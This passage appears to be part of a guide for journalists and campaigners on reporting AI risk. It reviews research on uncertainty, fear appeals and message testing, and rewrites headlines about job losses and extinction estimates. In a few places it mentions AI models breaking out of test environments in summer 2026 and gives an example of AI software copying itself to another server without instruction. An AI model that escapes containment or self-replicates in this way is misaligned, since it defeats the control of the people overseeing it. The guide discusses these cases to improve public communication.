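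*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the least concerned AI experts knew the least about basic ideas in AI safety, such as the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves. Learning about these ideas may make people more worried, but people who find the subject implausible also have little reason to study it.

A story that quotes one researcher who expects extinction and one who dismisses it would suggest that the field is split into two camps. The story should centre on the typical researcher in the 2023 survey, who thought a catastrophe unlikely but far from impossible. Dissenters such as Hubinger and LeCun should then get space to explain why they disagree, as should those who, like Dietterich, object to the question.

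### Will readers trust a number with a range?

Reporters sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make readers distrust the whole story. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, describes five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested this with 5,780 people. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty when it was stated, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source. Most of that loss came from vague verbal statements, such as that the true figure could be higher or lower, rather than from numerical ranges.

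In two British experiments by John Kerr and colleagues (2022), people trusted balanced messages about COVID-19 vaccines as much as persuasive ones, and trusted balanced messages about nuclear power more than persuasive ones. Charlotte Dries and colleagues (2024) found that admitting uncertainty at the start protected trust when the evidence later changed. This matters for AI because forecasts about it change often.

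These results apply best to job figures, where a range describes uncertainty about something people can count. Disagreement between experts is a different kind of uncertainty. In a 2020 review, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people about it usually reduced trust or had other negative effects. A story that reports experts' conflicting estimates of extinction risk may therefore lose some readers' trust. Journalists should still report the disagreement, but they can explain the reasons for it.

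"Between 5% and 10%" only means that the median opinions on two questions were 5% and 10%. The phrasing makes the range sound like a margin of error, as if the truth probably lies between those figures.

Probabilities are easier to misread when they are given only in words. In a study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that readers of climate reports took phrases such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase reduced the misreading. A story about AI could do the same by writing "unlikely (about 5%)".

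The format of a number can also matter. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which members of the public gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning. Because the experiment changed both the format and the examples, we can't tell which caused the difference, and nobody knows whether experts would react as strongly. Still, the result is a good reason to print a number in the form the person gave it.

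### Does human-like language frighten people?

Critics often blame journalists for writing that AI "thinks", "wants" or "decides". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such words change readers' views. Americans read seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without human-like language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who instead read warnings about the dangers of AI.

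The human-like language made little or no difference to almost all the views measured, including whether AI would replace workers and whether it was good for society. The combined results also favoured no effect on views about loss of control. The warnings made people more negative about AI's effect on society, but not more likely to expect AI to replace workers. They also seemed to lower confidence in safety testing, but people answered different questions about testing before and after reading, which could explain some of that change.

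One reading session can't show how years of seeing AI described with words like "thinks" might affect readers. Still, an editor with ten minutes to improve a story should check its claims rather than look for such words.

The better reason to avoid human-like language is accuracy. "The AI wanted to escape" describes a motive that nobody observed. "The AI copied itself to another server without an instruction to do so" describes an event, and may be more alarming. Removing every human-like verb can also mislead. If nobody at a company told its software to access a server, "The company's software accessed a server" omits the most important fact, which is that the software acted without instruction.

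### What suicide-reporting guidelines offer

Journalists already have guidelines for covering suicide, because reporting on it can lead to more deaths. The World Health Organization advises them not to describe the method, use sensational headlines or attribute a suicide to a single cause. It also recommends telling readers where to find help and covering people who have coped with a crisis.

The evidence for these rules is unusually good. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of news about celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by 13% afterward. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

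Nobody has found a similar effect from news about AI. Readers can't imitate an extinction or a round of layoffs the way they can imitate a suicide. Workers and voters also need to know what AI may do to them, while readers rarely need to know how someone died. A guideline that kept AI warnings off the front page, as some guidelines do for suicides, could hide an important public danger to prevent a harm that researchers haven't demonstrated.

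Some of the advice carries over. A story about layoffs shouldn't name AI as the only cause when interest rates and poor sales also contributed, and a feature about people frightened by AI should include someone who has learned to live with the fear. Helpline details belong in a story about suicide or severe distress, but if they appear at the end of every article about AI, readers might think they ought to be in crisis.

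The comparison applies best to violence. If someone attacks an AI company out of fear of extinction, others could copy the attack. Reporters can explain the motive without describing how to make the weapon or printing pages of the attacker's writings.

### A job headline rewritten

In September 2026, the consultancy McKinsey published a forecast of how US jobs will change. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimated that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations may need to move to new jobs. The same day, Gonzalez (2026) used that figure in the Semafor headline *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*. A more accurate version would be:

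> **6 to 16 million US workers may have to change jobs over the next decade, McKinsey estimates**
>
> AI and other trends will shrink some occupations, but the economy could add more jobs than automation replaces

| Original | Rewrite | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Around 11 million" | "6 to 16 million" | The result depends on how fast employers automate and how that affects demand for workers. |
| "face AI displacement" | "have to change jobs" | McKinsey counted people who may need new work, not people it expects to stay unemployed. |
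| AI as the only cause | "AI and other trends" | The forecast also covers other automation and wider changes in the economy. |
| No period | "over the next decade" | Eleven million people in one year would be a crisis. |
| No source | "McKinsey estimates" | Readers can consider that McKinsey sells advice to companies on such changes. |
| No mention of new jobs | "could add more jobs" | Without this, readers may assume that total employment will fall. |

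The word "may" stays because it was correct in the original. The article could add that 11 million is about one in 15 Americans who now have jobs.

Ramírez and colleagues also found that only about one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining. The article should report this near the top, since the new version isn't meant to comfort readers.

### An extinction headline rewritten

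Maxwell's headline about Hubinger was *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. It could have been:

> **Anthropic safety researcher puts chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%**
>
> Evan Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about future systems. Half of AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more, with no deadline, while some scientists reject such estimates

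| Original | Rewrite | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Says There's" | "puts" | "There's" makes the chance sound like a fact that he discovered. |
| "10%" | "above 10%" | He gave a minimum, not an exact figure. |
| No period | "within a decade" | A risk over ten years is much more urgent than the same risk over a thousand. |
| "Researcher" | "safety researcher" | Readers learn that he studies the subject, and that he works for a company that builds AI. |
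| "'All Humans'" | "everyone" | The meaning is clear without quotation marks, which can look like mockery. |
| No mention of existing AI | "future systems" | He considered the risk from existing models low. |
| No other views | The 2023 survey and the dissenters | Readers can see that his estimate is high but not eccentric. |

Hubinger's job could bias him to overstate or understate the risk. Warnings can make a company's products sound powerful, but they can also bring regulation that the company doesn't want. The article should name his employer and let readers judge how much that matters.

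### Does calm wording hide the danger?

Some campaigners would object that careful phrasing makes an emergency sound routine, and they have a point about some hedges. If experts said that everyone might die, "Some experts suggest AI could potentially pose challenges" is an inaccurate report of what they said.

The rewritten headline about Hubinger, however, still says that AI may kill everyone within a decade, and is arguably more alarming than the original, which had no date. An accurately worded story can still have a large headline and run on the front page. When something has already happened, such as the break-outs of AI models from test environments in the summer of 2026, reporters should state it without "could" or "may".

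Fewer people may click on a calmly worded story, and readers who skim it may miss how serious the news is. But a reporter who exaggerates to reach those readers will have no stronger words left if the evidence gets worse.

### Does any number mislead?

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. A figure like "10%" looks like the result of a calculation, and many readers will remember the number and forget who gave it.

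But leaving out numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. A "serious risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 60% to another, and neither would know they disagreed. AI Impacts also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on some view of the danger. Stating the guess openly makes it easier to criticise.

Reporting a number is defensible when the story also gives the event, the period, any conditions and the name of the person who gave the number. Irving's 50% had no period, so a reporter should ask him for one. If he doesn't have one, the story would do better to explain why he is worried and leave out the 50%. Reporters also shouldn't press a scientist who doesn't want to give a number, because readers will probably remember a figure invented to end an interview longer than anything else the scientist said.

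## How to join a warning to something people can do

An accurate warning can still leave readers with no idea what to do. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested fear appeals, which describe a danger in order to change what people think or do. Most of the tests concerned health topics such as smoking and disease. On average, the messages persuade people a little, and they work better when they recommend an action that would reduce the danger. Such an action is much harder to name for superintelligence than for a disease like tetanus, which people can prevent by getting vaccinated.

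### How people respond to a frightening message

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, set out to explain why some frightening messages persuade people and others fail. The resulting theory, the extended parallel process model, has four steps:

1. People judge the threat. They consider how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging* gives the example of people who know that certain industrial chemicals are harmful but assume their own water is clean. People who see little threat don't respond at all.
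2. If the threat seems serious, people become afraid and judge their efficacy. They ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy seems high, they act on the danger. Witte calls this danger control.
4. If efficacy seems low, they defend themselves against the fear instead, which Witte calls fear control.

The first two steps closely resemble the primary and secondary appraisals in Lazarus and Folkman's theory of stress. Fear control can take several forms. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, a study of 16 focus groups, counted people who denied the warning, stopped paying attention, or accused its writers of manipulation.

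Campaigners should be careful with this idea, because it lets them flatter themselves that anyone who disagrees is reacting to fear. Someone who calls extinction warnings marketing hype may be defending against fear, but may also have looked at the evidence and found it weak. Fear control is also hard to tell apart from indifference. According to a University of Pittsburgh lecture on the model, both can look like no response.

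Ferrara, Roberto and Witte describe a critical point at which perceived efficacy exceeds perceived threat. Another slide from the University of Pittsburgh lecture turns this into a calculation:

critical value = efficacy score − threat score

A person with a positive value will act on the danger, but someone with a negative value is already too scared, so messages to them should discuss only what they can do.

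This formula works badly for extinction. Suppose people rate severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy from 1 to 5 each. Someone who fully accepts the warning gives a threat score of 5 + 5 = 10. The highest possible efficacy score is also 10, so the result can't be positive, even with a perfect remedy. Adding the two kinds of efficacy is also misleading. A useless petition that is easy to sign scores 5 for ease and 1 for effectiveness, a total of 6, although there is no reason to sign it. The four judgements are more useful as a checklist than when combined into one score.

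### The model applied to two messages

A payroll clerk who reads "AI will wipe out payroll departments by 2028" sees a severe threat that clearly applies to her but is not told what she can do about it. If she already knows of a good alternative job, she may start applying. If not, the model predicts that she will look for reasons to disbelieve the forecast or stop reading about it.

Her union could write this instead:

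> The company plans to automate payroll data entry by June. It has reserved 12 posts in its audit team for payroll staff who pass a six-week course. Staff can take the course in working hours, and applications close on March 14.

The reserved posts give her a reason to think the course would help, and the working hours make it feasible. If 40 clerks are competing for the 12 posts, the message has to include that fact.

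Now take "AI could kill everyone within ten years, and hardly anyone is trying to stop it." The severity could not be higher. Because extinction would happen to everyone, a reader's susceptibility is simply how likely they think it is. Adding "Call your senator!" supplies an easy action but no reason to think it would work. A campaign in favour of an imaginary state bill could write:

> Some AI researchers think advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. On May 6 a state senate committee will vote on a bill that would require outside experts to test the most powerful systems before release. Two of the committee's nine members are undecided. The bill would not remove the danger, but testers could catch some failures early. If you live in either member's district, you can call their office in five minutes.

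This is far more modest than "help save humanity", but readers can check every part of it. Fewer of them can act on it, because most live elsewhere.

### Do warnings without advice backfire?

People who teach the model often warn that frightening messages do harm if they don't offer a remedy. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, for example, cautions that health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce a risk. The largest test of this is a meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled results from earlier studies, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a fear appeal with those who saw a milder message or none, and measured how far their attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved in the recommended direction.

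| Type of fear appeal | Average effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending something people must repeat | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

An effect of 0.29 means that about 61% of people who saw a fear appeal scored above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the appeals had no effect. Messages without efficacy information still worked, but only about half as well as messages with it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

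Some fear appeals fail even though the average effect is positive. In one experiment with antismoking messages in the meta-analysis, the fear appeal had an effect of 0.81 with strong efficacy information and −0.01 with weak information. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), an earlier study, found that strong fear appeals with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. The average effect can still be positive if more people are persuaded than become defensive.

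A smoker who reads that smoking causes cancer knows to quit, even if the message doesn't say so. Many of the health messages "without efficacy information" therefore reached people who already knew what to do. Most people who read a warning about extinction from AI don't know what to do, so its effect may be smaller than 0.21.

Researchers still disagree about the evidence on fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute between critics, who think fear appeals work only in rare cases, and defenders, who point to results like Tannenbaum's. *Appeals* (2022), an encyclopedia entry, concludes that they work only when people perceive high efficacy. Much of the disagreement comes from which studies each side counts as evidence. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people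 did. They found very few, and in those the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

Research on fear appeals is weakest on whether they change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference. According to the Communication Initiative's summary of the review, fear appeals in some studies lowered people's intention to get vaccinated or their belief that the vaccine would work.

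Making a message more frightening doesn't seem to help. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide, but the result gives no reason for a writer who has already said that everyone might die to describe how it would happen.

### Does the action work, or is it merely easy?

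Campaigns would do better to explain why an action would work than to stress how easy it is, as they often do, according to *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022). Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they stated that the recommended action was effective and 0.18 when they didn't discuss its effectiveness. Reassuring people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with the reassurance, 0.31 without).

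This does not independently confirm the 2015 results, because Dolores Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses and 143 of the 158 comparisons came from the earlier collection. The finding about self-efficacy is also less certain than it looks, because only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy information separately from response efficacy information. That experiment, about exercise, had 40 people per comparison and found the largest effect for the message with no efficacy information. With so few people, the margin of error is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the result is weak evidence either way.

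Telling people "It's easy!" is also much weaker than giving them practical help. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) quotes Albarracín's advice that training people in the skills they need will usually work better than fear alone. When a union sits down with the payroll clerk to fill in her application, it gives her practical help that none of these texts offered.

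About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied concerned health. The 11 comparisons about the environment had an average effect of only 0.06. AI is more like an environmental problem than like flossing, because one person's action barely changes the outcome. A campaign about AI is therefore likely to have an effect closer to 0.06 than to 0.35.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

The best evidence on warnings about a shared danger comes from an experiment on climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about the emissions from meat and dairy. Finally,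 they could do a dull task, picking out certain numbers on up to eight pages, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

One message that described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten messages. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate.

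Different interventions did best on the other outcomes. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points out of 100, and writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. None of the interventions increased tree planting. The closest thing in the experiment to efficacy information was a message about successful collective action. Among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately, it increased policy support but not the number of trees they planted.

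The gloomy message may have made people feel that planting trees was pointless, as Witte's model would predict. Or they may simply have run out of patience. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and the task came at the end of the survey. Adjusting for time accounted for some of the reduction but not all, so both explanations could be partly right.

If the same pattern holds for AI, a frightening thread about extinction could spread widely while making its readers less willing to do anything difficult. A campaign that counted only shares would judge it a success. Vlasceanu and colleagues also describe a linked study in which academics and members of the public predicted the results. Neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting, which suggests that testing a message is more reliable than relying on experience.

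### Reporting on solutions, and the trouble with hope

Constructive journalism, or solutions journalism, covers what people are doing about a problem and how well it works. In a 2019 experiment by Karen McIntyre, people who read about an effective solution to a social problem felt less negative and liked the article more than people who read about an ineffective solution or none. They were no more likely to act or to say they would. But in another 2019 study, by Denise Baden and colleagues, people who saw solution-focused stories felt better and said they were more inclined to act than people who saw catastrophic ones.

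The two studies had similar results for feelings but different results for intentions, and neither gives good evidence of a change in behaviour. Feeling less miserable after reading the news is worth something by itself, if the story is accurate. A solutions story about layoffs could follow people through a retraining scheme and report how many dropped out. One about loss of control could explain what outside testers found in an AI system and what their tests can't detect. Nobody has a proven way to keep superintelligence under control, so a story that presented testing as the solution would be false.

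Hope can reduce people's motivation if it comes from the belief that the problem is shrinking. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) gave people optimistic or pessimistic messages about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic message made people less distressed, but also less worried about the risk and less motivated to reduce emissions. In surveys by Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019), Americans who were hopeful because they thought people could solve climate change supported climate policy more, while those who trusted God or nature to solve it supported policy less. The surveys can't show that either kind of hope caused the difference, but "people are working on this and need support" is probably a better message than "this will be fine".

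### Scientific consensus and support for AI

The closest experiments on AI concern its benefits rather than its dangers. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), in *Science Communication*, reports two experiments on whether telling people that scientists agree makes them more supportive. The messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. People who read them thought that more scientists agreed, which was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these were linked to support.

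An indirect effect is the product of two estimates. For example, if a message raised perceived agreement by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived agreement was associated with 0.2 standard deviations more support for AI, the indirect effect would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. Random assignment shows that the message raised perceived agreement, but not that perceived agreement increased support, because optimists may both see more agreement and support AI more.

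The experiments also examined "collective scientific efficacy", meaning how well people think scientists can work together. The route through hope was stronger among people who rated this highly, and the route through beliefs was stronger among people who rated it low. Because this is confidence in scientists, not the public's confidence in what it can achieve together, the result doesn't show that telling citizens they can make a difference would move them to act. It does suggest that hope may depend on trust in the people doing the work, as it did among Ojala's Swedish children.

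Such messages may achieve little. In a larger study, Geiger (2024) tested a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The statement corrected their estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised their belief in climate change by no more than about 0.1 and did not directly change their support for public action.

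Scientists largely agree about climate change but not about how likely AI is to cause extinction, so a message claiming consensus on that probability would be untrue, whether it called the risk high or low.

### Dangers and benefits in the same message

People tend to assume that the more beneficial something is, the less dangerous it is. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks as lower, though the text didn't mention risk. Something similar may happen with AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a survey of 2,142 Americans, found that a positive message about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. Battiston and colleagues likewise found that a balanced statement raised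 demand for political intervention less than a pessimistic one.

These changes may be reasonable, since a real benefit is a good reason to accept some risk or to prefer lighter regulation. But it is a mistake to conclude that the risk itself is smaller, because discovering a cancer drug doesn't make an AI system less likely to escape control.

"AI could cure every disease or kill us all" encourages this mistake, because it sounds like the toss of a coin. A clearer version would be:

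> AI could help scientists find new drugs years sooner. The same progress could produce systems that people can't control, and better drugs would not make that less likely. Supporters of mandatory testing think it would reduce the danger. Opponents reply that if testing delays AI, it will delay the drugs too.

Readers can now see both the danger and what people might have to give up to reduce it, and they can disagree about whether it is worth it. For jobs, the equivalent is to report losses and gains separately. If AI eliminated 10 million jobs and created 11 million, "AI will add a million jobs" would be correct but would leave out the 10 million people who had to find new work. A 58-year-old insurance clerk who loses her job in Ohio may not be able to take a new one as an electrician at a data centre in Texas.

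Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis suggests that campaigners can mention AI's benefits without weakening their case if they answer the opposing argument. Messages that raised an opposing argument and answered it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that left it unanswered were slightly less persuasive. A reporter, who isn't trying to persuade anyone, should include an important benefit even if there is no answer to it.

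### Actions for a worker, a voter and a professional

A recommended action should be something that the reader can do and that could change something specific.

| Reader | Action | What it could change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Ask which tasks the employer will automate, and when | How early the worker can prepare | The employer may not know or may not answer |
| Worker | Bargain with colleagues over the use of AI | Notice, retraining, severance pay and workload | One person has little bargaining power |
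| Worker | Train for a job that local employers are filling | Chances of finding new work | Costs time and often money |
| Voter | Contact their own legislator before a vote on a particular bill | That legislator's vote | Unlikely to matter if the legislator has already decided |
| Professional who buys AI | Ask for independent test results before signing | What the seller has to test | A small customer has little influence |
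| Professional who builds AI | Report a safety failure and record the response | Whether the company fixes it | May put their job at risk |

Some of these actions have worked before. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. But the writers had a strong union and skills that were hard to replace, and most payroll clerks don't have those advantages.

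Some kinds of training have better evidence behind them. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) examined randomized trials of US programmes that trained people for jobs in particular industries, and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. These programmes screened applicants and worked closely with employers, so the results don't justify advising every worried worker to take an online course in AI.

Contacting a legislator can also work. In an experiment by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015), a few phone calls from constituents made Michigan state legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. Few voters or lobbyists were fighting over that bill, so a call to a US senator about a law that AI companies oppose would probably matter much less. Voters who think the danger is exaggerated can also call to oppose such a law.

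The actions for professionals are more speculative because nobody has tested them in this way, but they are still worth including in a message to the right audience. A hospital manager choosing between two AI systems, for example, can ask questions that most readers can't. California passed a law in 2025 protecting certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which makes reporting somewhat safer for them.

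Asking people to do something once may work better than asking them to keep doing it, since fear appeals in Tannenbaum's meta-analysis were more effective for one-time actions. "Call before May 6" is also easier to finish than "stay informed about AI", which has no stopping point for an anxious reader.

### Why empty actions and false reassurance fail

Calculating a carbon footprint is a good example of an empty action. British Petroleum first developed and promoted the carbon footprint calculator, and environmental agencies and charities have long encouraged people to use it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared feedback about carbon footprints with other methods and found that it failed to change people's behaviour.

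Offering people a small action can do harm if they overestimate what it achieves, because they may then support larger measures less. In experiments that David Hagmann and colleagues published in 2019, people supported a carbon tax less after learning about a cheap alternative, enrolling households in green energy by default. When the researchers disclosed how little the alternative would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and people still liked the alternative. Campaigners who ask people to sign a petition about AI should therefore say how small a step that is.

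Taking a small step doesn't always make people less likely to take a larger one. In the 63-country experiment, people who were willing to share climate information also planted more trees, though motivated people may simply do more of everything.

False reassurance may work for a while, but people lose trust when the truth comes out. During Britain's epidemic of "mad cow disease", ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them fed his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably infected people. A public inquiry later concluded that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake that left people feeling betrayed and less willing to believe the government about other risks. An employer who promises that AI will not eliminate any jobs, or an AI company that promises its next model can't escape control,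 risks losing the public's trust in the same way.

Sometimes a writer can't honestly suggest an action that would be useful to most readers. The writer can then explain who has the power to reduce the danger and what they have decided so far. There is no need to invent a task for readers at the end, since fear appeals persuaded people slightly on average even when they included nothing about whether people could act or whether acting would help.

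## How to choose and test a message about AI risk

Campaigners who want rules for advanced AI disagree about which danger to mention first. A campaign for the imaginary state bill on outside testing of AI systems could choose among three strategies:

- Lead with extinction: "AI could escape human control and kill everyone."
- Lead with present harms: "Companies sell AI companions to children, and no outside expert has to check them first."
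- Start with present harms, describe a real incident in which an AI system got out of control, then explain how a more powerful system could cause a catastrophe.

Messages about present harms have done best in surveys so far, and the three-step version did best in a set of focus groups. Some campaigners respond that people who mainly fear extinction should say so. No experiment appears to have compared all three strategies, and most tests have asked people which messages they find convincing rather than recording what they do after hearing them.

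### A ranking with extinction at the bottom

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against leading with extinction in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

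This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well because people have to choose between them. On an ordinary rating scale, they might give every warning 6 out of 7. Each person also saw each message 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18), which makes the ranking more reliable.

However, a forced ranking can't show whether any message works. One of the 18 messages would have come first and another last even if all of them, or none of them, would have persuaded people to write to their senators. Nobody read a neutral text, so the messages can only be compared with each other.

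The paper's test was meant to find which messages were most likely to "mobilize" people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Participants only picked messages on a screen, so the test didn't record anyone taking action. The researchers' focus groups also gave reason to doubt the winning theme, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

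Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. In one of the mental health messages, a speaker described AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People disliked this message so much that it pulled the theme's score below zero. Without it, the theme would have scored zero, because people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. One clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

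Existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" and Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* repeats the claim. A campaign aimed at students therefore shouldn't rely on the national ranking.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say they want the public to demand rules. That goal doesn't obviously bias them against extinction messages, because they take the danger seriously and an effective message about it would have helped them. But they argue against such messages first and then present the test as validating their argument, which may explain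 why they draw such strong conclusions from a ranking.

### Other tests of the same question

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a randomized trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 people. According to ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, arguments about AI's environmental effects made people most willing to act. Job losses ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last.

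Extinction came at the bottom in two tests that used different methods, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. But their results for jobs differed: it was the top theme in one test and unimpressive in the other. (Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test the environment.) The advice to "lead with present harms" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which harm. The middle of the trial's ranking may also be unreliable. If each person in the trial read one argument, there were about 300 people per argument, and two percentages near 50% would have to differ by about 8 points to be statistically significant.

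The trial was also meant to help campaigners. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request for this research, promised evidence they could use immediately. It listed the Climate Emergency Fund among Social Change Lab's recent funders. ZNetwork reports that this fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. A ranking topped by the environment suits such a funder, though it may still be right. The plan to measure actions such as signing a petition was better than asking people what they found compelling. The request also warned that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it.

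A third test had more encouraging results for warnings about losing control. For *UK Compass*, the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 British adults in December 2025. People listened to recordings of five policy messages and turned a dial from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, to show how persuasive they found each moment. Afterwards they gave each message a considered rating.

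The message about preventing "runaway risks" and keeping AI under human control finished at 66.1 on the dial, the lowest of the five. The message proposing an independent regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems finished at 72.2. The first message still finished well above neutral and only six points below the second, although *UK Compass* calls it "the argument people do not engage with".

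People also rated the runaway-risk message higher once they had time to think. Among the group that the report calls Alarmed Populists, almost all of whom are worried about AI, its considered rating was 77, compared with 79 for the regulator message. An optimistic message about innovation and growth had the lowest considered rating overall, 67.1, even though it had done better than the runaway-risk message on the dial. A campaign that looked only at first reactions would have dropped the runaway-risk message instead of the optimistic one.

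*UK Compass* concludes that the best predictor of a message's success is whether it names who is responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. This is plausible and fits research on efficacy. But the five messages it tested also differed in subject, tone and policy, so the test can't separate the effect of naming a culprit from other effects, such as sympathy for artists in the copyright message.

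### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues predict that most people will dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", for three psychological reasons. People underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress sounds unrealistic to them. They engage more with information that relates to their own lives. According to terror management theory, they also defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred this prediction from other subjects and have no direct evidence about AI.

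Evidence for the theory has weakened. In a classic 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked American students to write about either their own death or something harmless. Those who wrote about death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,220 people at 21 laboratories but could not reproduce the effect, even in laboratories that followed the original researchers' advice.

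Supporters of the theory replied that the project had broken its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants, and that the effect appeared in some of the data once those laboratories were excluded. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the results under many different inclusion rules, and the evidence still mostly counted against the effect.

The failed replication tested how people judge essays about their country, not whether they ignore warnings. It is therefore weak evidence about whether people ignore warnings about AI, and a successful replication would have been too. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are more relevant. People who read extinction headlines in them came to see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, which is evidence against the claim that people ignore such messages.

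The paper's own counterexample is also a problem for the theory that reminders of death make people shut out a message. The paper accepts that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion, and explains that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima or remembered bombed cities. If the theory were right, the film should have failed, because its audience had more vivid reminders of death than anyone who hears about superintelligence. Its success suggests that the obstacle for messages about AI is the lack of anything familiar to picture, rather than the reminder of death.

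### The case for saying it openly

Nate Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who fear superintelligence should say so plainly, because listeners take a danger less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it.

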